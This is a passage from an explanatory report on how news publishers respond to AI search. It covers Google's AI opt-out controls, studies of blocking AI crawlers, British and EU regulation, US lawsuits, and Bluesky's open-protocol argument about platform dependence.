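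Brookings has a different concern, which it calls a "double bind". Publishers that lose traffic to AI products turn to licensing for income, and increasingly have to get it from the same companies that took the traffic. A newspaper that relied on monthly payments from Google might hesitate to leave the scheme or to support regulation that Google opposed. Publishers also depended on Google under the old exchange, but visits gave them a chance to win subscribers who would come back without Google's help, which a licence fee doesn't.

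The collective avoids part of this problem because publishers lead it and the licensee doesn't divide the pool. Leeds contrasted its rules with "another black-box payment experiment". But the collective still depends on the licensee, Yahoo, for information about how often Scout used each page and how much money Scout made, so members need someone independent to check both figures.

Competition law may limit how hard the collective can bargain. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists antitrust risk and doubts about enforcing the licences among the open legal questions in *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*. Thousands of competitors that agree on a common price can look like a cartel. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the music collectives' blanket licences were not automatically illegal, partly because songwriters remained free to sell their rights separately.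 The collective gives its members the same freedom, which should help it in court. That freedom also lets the most valuable members leave whenever an AI company offers them a better deal, which would make the catalogue worth less to everyone who stayed.

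## What publishers can refuse, by blocking, regulation or lawsuit

Since the end of August 2026, website owners around the world have been able to keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without giving up their ordinary search listings. Google can still answer a searcher's question because other sites usually have similar information. A publisher that opts out alone loses its links in the answer and still loses the readers whom the answer satisfies. Refusing would give publishers more power if many did it together, or if courts decided that AI companies need permission to use their work.

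### One crawler for links and answers

Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary results and AI answers, so publishers that blocked it to stay out of AI Overviews also disappeared from ordinary results. A milder option was the nosnippet tag, which tells Google not to show text from a page. The tag applied to AI answers but also affected the snippet in ordinary results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google May Let Sites Opt Out Of AI Search Features*, and people have less reason to click on a result that shows only a title.

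Each side's power in a negotiation depends on what it would lose if the talks failed. Suppose Google sends a newspaper 1,000 visits a day, 80 of them through links in AI answers. When the newspaper could refuse only by blocking Googlebot, it risked all 1,000 visits, while Google risked losing one source among many. Now the newspaper can refuse while risking at most 80 visits, but Google still loses very little, so it has no new reason to pay the newspaper to come back.

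A newspaper that blocks all of OpenAI's crawlers loses visits from ChatGPT, but its listings on Google are unaffected.

### What each control leaves open

The main controls available in December 2026 are:

| What the publisher wants to refuse | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover | "Exclude" setting in Google's Search Console | Google can answer from other sites and still use the pages for ordinary search |
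| Training of Google's Gemini models, and answers in the Gemini app | Google-Extended in robots.txt | AI answers in Search can still draw on the pages |
| Everything in Google Search | noindex tag | The site loses its ordinary listings too |
| Citations in ChatGPT's search | Block on OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT may still fetch a page at a user's request |
| Training of OpenAI's models | Block on GPTBot | OpenAI may find copies of the text elsewhere |

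Google began testing the Search Console setting in Britain in June. It reached all websites by 31 August, according to a Google note quoted in Fernandez's *Google's AI opt-out control is now live on every site* (2026). Sites are included unless their owners change the setting. An exclusion generally takes a few days, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. Owners can apply it to a whole site or to a section such as a recipe folder, but not yet to individual articles. They also can't leave AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews.

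Google promises not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. It also warns that other sites' content will remain in its answers and "may appear similar to yours".

Google sometimes puts Top Stories, its box of news headlines, inside an AI Overview. An analyst quoted in Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* expects newspapers and other sites that opt out of Google's AI search features to lose their place in those boxes. Google hasn't confirmed this.

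Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, and research by Kim and colleagues in 2025 found that some kinds, including AI-related ones, rarely check it. American law may not help publishers when a crawler ignores the file. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, the federal judge in New York hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI, compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass and dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that ignoring it amounted to breaking through a technical barrier.

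### What opting out of Google's answers costs

Until December, publishers had to make this decision without knowing how many visits were at stake. Some in Britain, including the *Daily Mail*, were waiting for click data before testing the opt-out (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). On 1 December Google began showing site owners their clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

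Google said at the same time that its AI features send websites "billions of clicks" every week. Two billion would be less than one click a week for each of the 2.5 billion people who, by Google's June count, used AI Overviews in a month. Google added that half of the sites that appear in its AI features daily have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Like Google's earlier statements about its links, this leaves out the visits that the answers prevented.

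The claim did not hold for most of the websites that Wilson-Beales (2026) examined in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, though he cautions that they aren't a fair sample. Every site appeared more often in AI features in the later of the two periods he compared, but click-through rates fell for most of them. He suggests that publishers add up their clicks from AI features to see how much traffic they would put at risk by opting out. They should lose less than that, because some of those readers would find the site in the ordinary results.

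One site opted out to measure this. It estimated that AI features had been sending it 21% of its clicks, and saw a possible rise in clicks on its regular listings, according to Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*. To make up the whole loss, clicks on those listings would have to rise by

0.21 / 0.79 = 27%

If a site gets 8% of its clicks from links in AI answers, the share Agarwal and Sen found, its other clicks would have to rise by about 9% to make up for losing those. Even that is a lot to expect while an answer built from other sites stays at the top of the page.

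### What happened to news sites that blocked AI crawlers

News sites have been blocking AI companies through robots.txt since 2023, long before Google offered its new setting. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied how this affected the sites' traffic. They selected 30 large newspaper sites, used archived robots.txt files to find when each first blocked OpenAI-related crawlers, and took estimates of total visits from Similarweb. About 80% of the top publishers blocked AI crawlers in 2023, but at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare sites that had blocked them with sites that had not yet blocked them or never did.

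In the 12 weeks after a block, weekly visits fell by about 10% relative to the comparison sites, according to the February 2026 version. The first version, released in December 2025, gave a fall of 23% in total visits and 14% in visits by people. In the later version, visits by people also seem to fall, but the estimate is too noisy to confirm it.

A tenth of a newspaper's readers would be a surprisingly large loss from blocking, because ChatGPT sent publishers very few visits in 2023 and even now all chatbots together supply less than 1% of pageviews. Similarweb's totals may include automated visits, so part of the fall could be crawlers that stopped coming. The comparison group is also small. If 80% of the 30 sites blocked the crawlers, only about six never did, and any unrelated change at those six could distort the result.

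Zhao and Berman note that some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. These publishers may have found blocking unhelpful, but some may have signed licensing deals that required them to give OpenAI access. The study gives no reason to think blocking will bring readers back, and only weak evidence that it drives them away.

A second study, *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026), tracked 8,082 news and media sites each month from January 2022 to December 2025 to see where visits go. It counted only blocks on crawlers that gather pages for answers, not those that gather text for training. By the end, 3,224 of the sites had blocked at least one AI service at some point.

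Zhou and colleagues studied Perplexity, the service with the longest traffic record, and found that sites that blocked its crawler received 46% to 48% fewer visits from it than they otherwise would have. The remaining visits may have come from links that Perplexity found on other sites, or from pages it fetched when users asked for them. For most publishers, losing half the visits from every chatbot would reduce total pageviews by less than 0.5%.

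### Why a single refusal changes so little

When a site blocked Perplexity, most of the visits it lost went to other sites of similar size that still allowed it. Large outlets block most often, so other large outlets gained. Zhou and colleagues measured visits, not citations, but the pattern suggests that Perplexity replaced the missing source with a comparable one. A newspaper that blocks Perplexity may therefore be helping its closest competitor.

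This makes an already concentrated market more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues measure concentration by adding up the squares of the sites' shares of visits and multiplying the sum by 10,000, so *n* sites with equal shares would score 10,000 / *n*. Perplexity scored 475 in 2025, as if about 21 equally popular sites shared all the visits it sent. Ordinary search scored 57, equivalent to about 175 sites.

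In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 1,000 Google searches with an AI Overview led to about 380 organic clicks, about 30 of them through the overview's own links. If eight pages are cited, each gets roughly four clicks. A site that opts out alone loses some or all of its four, and the overview still appears. If every usable source opted out and Google had to drop the overview, the 1,000 searches would produce about 610 organic clicks. Split equally among eight sites, the extra 230 would be about 29 clicks each.

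So all eight would be better off if they left together, but each loses a little by leaving alone. In practice far more than eight sites would have to agree. Suppose Google could use any of 20 sites to answer a question, and each had an 80% chance of opting out, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 did would be

0.8²⁰ = 1.2%

For a subject that only one source covers, such as a small town's school board, it would be 80%. Refusal is therefore most powerful for reporting that nobody else has, as long as other sites don't quickly rewrite it.

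Losing publishers might also hurt Google well before all of them had left, because its answers could get worse. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of this at other companies. The outlets that blocked AI services were disproportionately those considered reliable by Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites. As they did so, the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average and leaned further to the right. The reliability of the sites open to Google's Gemini hardly changed.

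Users may have seen less of this decline than the averages suggest, because visits displaced from reliable outlets tended to go to other reliable outlets. A fall in quality gives an AI company a reason to pay publishers only if the company or its users notice it. Publishers could try to refuse together, but a boycott by competitors carries antitrust risks, as does collective licensing.

### Britain's rules for Google

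Publishers' right to keep their content out of Google's AI answers is strongest in Britain. Under a 2024 law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for a company with "strategic market status" without first proving that it broke the law. The CMA gave Google that status in general search on 10 October 2025, proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026, and imposed them on 3 June. Most took effect on 3 December 2026.

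The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold pages from both training and grounding. Google may not lower a site's ranking or change how its ordinary listings appear because the site opted out. Google must also credit sources clearly in AI answers and tell publishers how often people see and click their links there. Google released its click data two days before the deadline.

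Publishers asked for control over individual pages because many sites have some material they could withdraw without serious harm and some they couldn't. A newspaper might want to withhold its investigations but leave its football results in. Google objected that page-level controls would require constant recrawling, which would raise costs for itself and publishers, and would give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence that more crawling would be needed, and that Google already offers similar page-level settings for other purposes. It gave Google until March 2027 to introduce the controls.

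Publishers and Google also disagreed about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Publishers feared that Google would use it to get around an opt-out from grounding. Google argued that a control over fine-tuning was unrelated to lost traffic and could harm sites that used the control, because the same models help rank ordinary results. The CMA sided with the publishers, but Google doesn't have to remove text that its models have already learned from.

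Many publishers, and Cloudflare, wanted Google to use a separate crawler for AI, which publishers could monitor and block themselves instead of trusting Google to honour a setting. The CMA considered this about as effective as the controls it chose, but less proportionate. It said Google could still pass pages between its internal systems, so someone would have to check its conduct either way. That is true, but publishers can't see inside Google, and a separate crawler would at least appear in their own server records.

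The rules bar Google from paying another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but allow it to use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages. More importantly, they don't require Google to pay anyone. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews were now so prominent that they would not dare to opt out, and several respondents asked the regulator to speed up its work on fair terms. The CMA said it would bring forward further measures "if needed".

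The CMA will be able to see whether publishers use the right, because Google's reports, due every six months for the first year, must include data on how many publishers use each control. If very few do, the CMA will also need to ask them why, since some may be content with the visits they get from AI answers and others may be too afraid of losing them.

Publishers outside Britain have the same setting because Google chose to offer it, and Google could change it more easily there.

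### The European Commission's investigation

In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation into whether Google exploited publishers by using their pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment or a chance to refuse, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. The Commission is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos for AI. The European Publishers Council and the German rights organisation Corint Media had filed complaints, PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices* reported.

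Unlike the CMA, the Commission generally has to establish that Google broke the law before it can order a change, unless Google offers binding commitments. The investigation has no legal deadline, and the CMA listed it among the developments to watch in its June 2026 decision. Since then, Google's worldwide opt-out has addressed part of the complaint about refusal, but not the complaint about payment or the question of whether Google broke the law before the opt-out existed.

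### Competition claims in American courts

American publishers have used competition law against Google and copyright law mostly against other AI companies. A competition claim depends on Google's power in search, so it wouldn't work against a small company that copied the same articles. Publishers can bring a copyright claim against a company of any size, but copyright protects only the wording and other original expression in an article.

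Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google on 12 September 2025. It alleges that Google forces publishers to supply material for AI answers as a condition of appearing in search, a practice lawyers call reciprocal dealing. The education company Chegg had made a similar claim that February. Penske could build on an August 2024 ruling in the US government's case against Google, in which the federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But Penske must also show that Google used this power to extract something separate, and that this harmed competition.

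Google disputes that AI answers are separate from Search, which it described to the CMA as "an integrated product and not merely a collection of separable features". If an American court agrees, publishers would be objecting to a change in a product's design, and judges are usually reluctant to tell companies how to design their products. In September 2025, Judge Mehta also declined to make Google offer publishers an AI opt-out as a remedy in the government's case.

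Google's new setting makes an order to provide an opt-out less urgent, but it also helps publishers by showing that Google can separate AI answers from ordinary listings when it has to. A publisher could still seek damages for the period from May 2024, when AI Overviews reached all American users, to August 2026, when American publishers gained a way to refuse them without giving up their ordinary snippets.

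### Copyright claims against AI companies

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. It argues that they copied millions of its articles without permission to build their products, and that ChatGPT and Microsoft's chatbot sometimes reproduced passages almost word for word. Other publishers, including Ziff Davis, have brought similar cases, and Judge Sidney Stein is hearing them together.

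OpenAI and Microsoft rely on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The companies say that a model learns patterns from articles to do something new, and that their chatbots don't replace newspapers. The publishers reply that the companies copied whole articles to build a competing source of news. On whether the chatbots compete with newspapers, the publishers can cite Turley's remarks, and OpenAI can cite its expert's analysis of users' visits.

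In the spring of 2025 Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. He dismissed the Times's state-law claim that the companies had unfairly appropriated its journalism, holding that federal copyright law overrides it. That was a significant loss for a publisher worried about AI search, because the state claim might have protected newly gathered facts, which copyright doesn't. The two sides were still disputing fair use in the filings that became public in September 2026.

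Judges elsewhere have disagreed about how to weigh harm to the market. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic's use of lawfully bought books to train its models was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. That same month Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm. But he wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing material. Newspapers have much better evidence of lost readers than those authors had.

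Both of those cases concerned training, and a court could permit training but still forbid the copying involved in indexing and grounding. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, raised this issue when it sued Perplexity in October 2024. Perplexity has answered that nobody owns publicly reported facts.

Perplexity is right about short factual answers. A newspaper can't use copyright to stop an AI search engine from stating who won an Oscar, even if the newspaper loses a visit as a result. Longer answers are riskier for the company. In November 2025 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, let a group of publishers proceed with their claim against the AI company Cohere over summaries that closely followed the wording and structure of their articles. The publishers still had to prove the claim.

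If courts adopt that distinction, a publisher could demand payment when an AI answer retells a critic's essay point by point, but not when it takes a single fact from a news report. AI companies could respond by drawing on more sources and taking less from each. That might satisfy the law without sending more readers to publishers.

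## Wang's argument about Big Tech's control of the internet

Publishers gain little by refusing Google's AI answers, because so many of their readers reach them through Google. Rose Wang objects to that kind of dependence. She argues that a few companies own the places where people publish and read online, and she wants users to own their identities and data so that they can leave without starting again. Her argument fits social media well but search less well, because publishers already own their websites and still need Google to send them readers.

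### From ownership to rent

Wang made her argument more fully at the SXSW festival in London in June 2026, as City AM reported in *Bluesky bets on the end of X and Meta’s social media grip*. She said a few corporations control what people see on social media, and that a new owner can change a platform's rules overnight. She had X in mind, which many of Bluesky's users left after Elon Musk bought it. She also blamed the advertising model, "dollars for eyeballs", and asked how most of the money could go to the creators, organisers and developers who build what people come for.

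Platforms can keep so much of the money because leaving them is expensive. Wang told Net Influencer that creators face "platform risk" because they can lose their audience when the algorithm changes and have to build a new one if they move elsewhere. For example, a creator who earns $50,000 a year from followers on one platform and would lose 60% of them by moving would give up $30,000 in the first year, if income fell in proportion. The platform could therefore worsen its terms by nearly that much before the creator would do better elsewhere. If the creator would lose only 5% of those followers, the limit would be $2,500, so making it easier to leave can also protect creators who stay.

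Developers face a similar risk. Mike Masnick, a technology writer who sits on Bluesky's board, says Twitter at first encouraged outsiders to build on its service, then shut many of them out under commercial pressure. In September 2026 he reported that X had closed off Nitter and Xcancel, two independent ways of reading its posts.

Ownership can leave creators free to move elsewhere, but it can't help people find them there. Wang's call for open companies to send one another traffic addresses that problem.

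At the summit Wang called Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei "monarchists", and Abu-Fadel reported no reasons for the label. If it describes power inside a company, it fits Zuckerberg best, because he controls most of the votes at Meta. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though he returned within days, and Anthropic set up a trust with the power to choose most of its directors. Wang may instead have meant the three men's influence over everyone else, which those arrangements don't determine.

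Wang doesn't look mainly to governments for a solution. In *Bluesky COO warns social media regulations could entrench Big Tech monopolies* (Hill), she warned that tighter social media rules, including bans for children, create costs that large companies can afford and small ones can't. That objection has less force against Britain's rules on AI answers, which apply only to Google.

Wang has a commercial interest in this argument because Bluesky competes with X and Meta's Threads, and people who leave them are its most likely new users. Twitter was also open in its early years, and Bluesky has yet to show that it can make money without the practices Wang criticises. Its chief executive, Toni Schneider, told Fichter and Seemann (2026) in *Interview mit dem Schweizer CEO von Bluesky Toni Schneider* that advertising would not be its main business.

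### Technofeudalism and its critics

Wang's word "technofeudalism" comes from a debate among left-wing economists and writers. The French economist Cédric Durand set out the theory in *Technoféodalisme* (2020), arguing that the largest digital companies profit mainly by controlling data and software that everyone else needs. In his account, users and businesses become tied to a platform much as peasants were tied to an estate, and the platform's owner invests to capture more of what others produce. Durand calls this predation and contrasts it with the usual capitalist way to profit, which is to make things more cheaply than competitors.

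Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, went further in *Technofeudalism* (2023), claiming that capitalism has ended. In his account, profit earned in markets has given way to "cloud rent", which platforms charge for access to customers. An app developer, for example, pays Apple up to 30% of sales made through its App Store. Varoufakis calls such businesses vassals and ordinary users "cloud serfs", because users add to the platforms' value with their posts, reviews and videos but aren't paid for them.

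The writer Evgeny Morozov replied to Durand and others in "Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason", a 2022 essay in *New Left Review*, arguing that the technology giants are capitalist firms. They spend heavily on research and equipment, compete with one another, and have to keep improving their products, whereas a feudal lord could live off an estate without improving it. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $49 billion on research and development and $52.5 billion on equipment such as data centres, together 29% of its revenue. Morozov also pointed out that capitalists have always taken some things without paying for them, so taking data without paying for it doesn't prove that a new system has arrived.

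Wang's argument doesn't depend on whether capitalism has ended. A capitalist firm can also charge too much for access when its customers have nowhere else to go, which economists have long called monopoly rent. The feudal comparison is useful only if it shows how that dependence works.

### Applying the comparison to search

The land is probably Google's search results, where people look for things, since the publisher owns its website, address and archive. Advertisers pay Google for the best positions there, much as shops pay higher rent on a busy street. A hotel may even buy an ad on searches for its own name to stop a competitor from appearing first.

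Publishers pay Google nothing for an ordinary listing, so if they owe it rent, the rent is the use of their pages. AI Overviews have made these terms worse by cutting clicks by more than a third on the searches where the overviews appear. Google can worsen the terms this much without losing publishers, which shows that it has a great deal of power.

But Google also has to pay other companies to reach users. Evidence in the American government's monopoly case showed that it paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and about $20 billion to Apple alone in 2022. It also faces real competition from ChatGPT, and it rebuilt its results page around AI within about two years. Google looks more like Morozov's competing capitalist than a feudal lord living off an estate.

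Competition of this kind doesn't necessarily help publishers, because search companies compete for users. Someone can switch from Google to ChatGPT in seconds, and publishers have to follow. Unlike serfs, who needed their lord's permission to leave, publishers can leave Google at any time, but they can't take their rankings or Google's users with them. If Google's competitors also give answers instead of links, publishers may do no better with five search companies than with one.

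### How the AT Protocol works

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of public rules that lets separate companies store accounts and build apps that work together. The company that owns a conventional social network controls every part of it. The AT Protocol divides the work:

| Part | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity directory | Records which server holds an account and which keys control it | Bluesky, with a planned move to an independent body |
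| Personal data server | Stores an account's posts, likes and list of people it follows | Bluesky, Blacksky, Eurosky, Northsky and individuals |
| Relay | Gathers new posts from all the servers into one stream | Bluesky, Blacksky and others |
| AppView | Turns the stream into threads, counts and timelines | Bluesky; Blacksky was building a complete one in January 2026 |
| Feed | Chooses and orders posts | Anyone who wants to |
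| App | Shows everything on the screen | Bluesky, Skylight, Blacksky and others |

The software engineer Dan Abramov compares this to blogs in *There Are No Instances in atproto* (2026). Google Reader and Feedly, two programs for following blogs, could both show the same blog, but neither owned it. When Google closed Reader in 2013, the blogs stayed where they were and people could follow them in Feedly. Similarly, Bluesky's app is one way of reading accounts that other apps can also read.

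Because feeds are a separate layer, users do not have to accept one company's ranking. Wang counted about 50,000 user-made feeds, including more than 250 about Taylor Swift, according to Grabien's *Bluesky COO*. New apps also benefit. A new video app usually struggles to attract viewers without videos, and people won't make videos for it without viewers. City AM gives the example of Skylight, a TikTok-style app by two developers, which could show videos that Bluesky users had already posted.

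### Moving an account

Each account has a permanent identifier, a string of letters and numbers that stays the same when the user's visible name changes. The visible name is a web domain, so a newspaper can use its own. The directory links the identifier to the name, the current server and a set of cryptographic keys. If a gardening writer moves from Bluesky's server to Eurosky's, the process works like this:

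1. The writer opens an account at Eurosky under the existing identifier, and the old server confirms the request with a signed message.
2. Eurosky's server imports a copy of the writer's posts, likes and follows, and then the pictures and videos.
3. The writer changes the directory entry to give Eurosky's address. A "rotation key", which proves the right to edit the entry, has to sign the change.
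4. The new server activates the account and the old one deactivates its copy. Apps look up the identifier and find the new address.

The writer keeps their followers because each follower's account stores the writer's identifier, not a server name. Eurosky offers a tool that does most of this for the user.

The third step is the most likely to fail if the old host is hostile. Every account has a rotation key that its server manages, and users can add their own keys, as Rob explains on his blog about the network. A user who has added a key and has a copy of their posts can leave without the old server's cooperation, but a user who never added one needs it. Wang has said that Bluesky's designers assumed the company itself might become "a future adversary", according to Grabien's *Bluesky COO*, but users get the full protection only if they prepare in advance.

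The directory is another weak point because whoever runs it could refuse to record a change, though they can't forge one without the right key. Bluesky owned the directory in October 2025, when its *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* (2025) described plans to transfer it to a Swiss association and make it easier for others to keep copies.

### How much of the network Bluesky runs

More than 99% of users still depended on Bluesky's infrastructure in January 2026, according to a review of the network's progress on the blog plurality.leaflet.pub. The review also cites Bluesky's October post for a figure of 99.99%, but the post doesn't contain that figure.

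The website arewedecentralizedyet.online measures how concentrated accounts are with the index that Zhou and colleagues used for visits from AI services, on which a single host with every account would score 10,000. If Bluesky hosts 99% of accounts, the index is at least

0.99² × 10,000 = 9,801

Economists call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 2,500, and Bluesky would have to host fewer than half of all accounts for it to fall below that. Mastodon, an older open network, is much less concentrated. According to *Bluesky downtime* (2025), its largest server held about 15% of accounts on the wider network it belongs to in April 2025, when a Bluesky outage led people to ask how a decentralised service could go down. But Mastodon users can't move to another server once their own has shut down, so leaving a host can be hard even on a network with many of them.

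Bluesky replies that it wants the network to rely less on the company. In its October post, it said it had begun letting people move back to its servers, to make trying another host less risky, and was making it easier to run servers for thousands of users. In March 2026 it funded a complete public copy of the network's data, according to *Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026). Independent operators have also made progress. *Bluesky Report* noted that by 2025 the first people were using Bluesky without any company-owned equipment, and that one of the company's engineers had run a relay for the whole network for $34 a month. Blacksky, a service that grew out of a community of Black users, built its own relay, data server and moderation system.

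Christine Lemmer-Webber, who helped write the standard that Mastodon uses, doubted in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (2024) that Bluesky should be called decentralised. She still granted that it offers a "credible exit", Bluesky's term for a realistic way to leave. Wang also promises this, and people can keep that option without using it.

The exit has worked for individuals, but nobody knows whether it would work if everyone left at once. mackuba.eu's *Introduction to AT Protocol* (2025) counted about 2,000 independent data servers, most of them small, according to the January review. If Bluesky closed and its 44 million accounts spread evenly among them, each would receive about 22,000. Someone would also have to pay. Blacksky relies on crowdfunding and has had technical help from Bluesky, while the Free Our Feeds campaign hopes to raise $30 million over three years for a foundation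 that would oversee the protocol's development, CJR reported.

### Bluesky's traffic to publishers

In Semafor's *How Bluesky earned its reputation* (2026), Wang said that journalists joined Bluesky because other platforms were limiting their reach, and that many platforms push posts with links down the page. Musk said in 2023 that X's algorithm gives links less attention because it favours time spent on X. Bluesky's basic feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, so a link doesn't lower a post's position.

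The best-known evidence that this helps publishers comes from *The Boston Globe*. In November 2024 Matt Karolian, a *Globe* executive, said Bluesky was already sending the paper three times as many visits as Threads, and that those visitors became paying subscribers at 4.5 times the rate. Threads then had about 275 million monthly users and Bluesky's app about 22 million, so Bluesky sent the *Globe* roughly 37 times as many visits per user. However, this is one newspaper's experience during a surge of interest in Bluesky after the American election, and a smaller share of Threads users than Bluesky users may have lived in the *Globe*'s home market.

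After the surge, the Bluesky app's monthly users fell from 22.1 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Similarweb figures in Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. The app had about 3 million daily users in July, The Desk reported, while Threads had 147 million. These figures leave out people who read Bluesky on its website or through other apps.

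Even if each of those 3 million people opened one publisher's link a day, Bluesky would send 21 million visits a week. That is about 1% of the two billion or more that Google says its AI features send. Bluesky can be a good source of readers for a newspaper that sells subscriptions, but it can't replace Google for publishers in general. Wang's proposal that open companies send one another traffic has the same limit, because they can only share the audiences they have.

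### Where Wang and Lanzone disagree

Lanzone wants the old exchange back. He does not object to powerful intermediaries as such, and hopes Yahoo will become an important one again. Wang objects to needing an intermediary whose owner can change the terms. If Google restored every lost click, Lanzone's complaint would largely disappear, but publishers would still have no protection against the next change to Google's results page.

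Publishers' history shows the limits of Wang's remedy. A newspaper with its own domain can change hosting companies without readers noticing, so it has had a portable identity and portable data since the 1990s. It still became dependent on Google, because owning an address doesn't bring readers to it. The AT Protocol adds a portable list of followers, which search engines have never given publishers. A gardening site with 20,000 followers could keep reaching them through another app if Bluesky became hostile to it. But it would still depend on search to reach someone who looks up how to kill dandelions once, because that person is unlikely to follow it.

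Portability also does not stop an AI company from summarising a public page. An AI search engine needs only a copy of the text, regardless of who hosts the page or controls the account. Open networks may even make copying easier. In August 2026 Bluesky (2026) introduced a service that lets developers download an archive of the whole public network. This helps them build competing apps but would be just as useful for collecting material for AI. Eurosky tells its users to treat everything in their accounts as public.

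In November 2024 a researcher published one million Bluesky posts for use in machine learning, then withdrew them after users complained. In March 2025 Bluesky proposed a setting that would let users say whether they accept uses of their data such as AI training. Like robots.txt, the setting would rely on companies to comply voluntarily.
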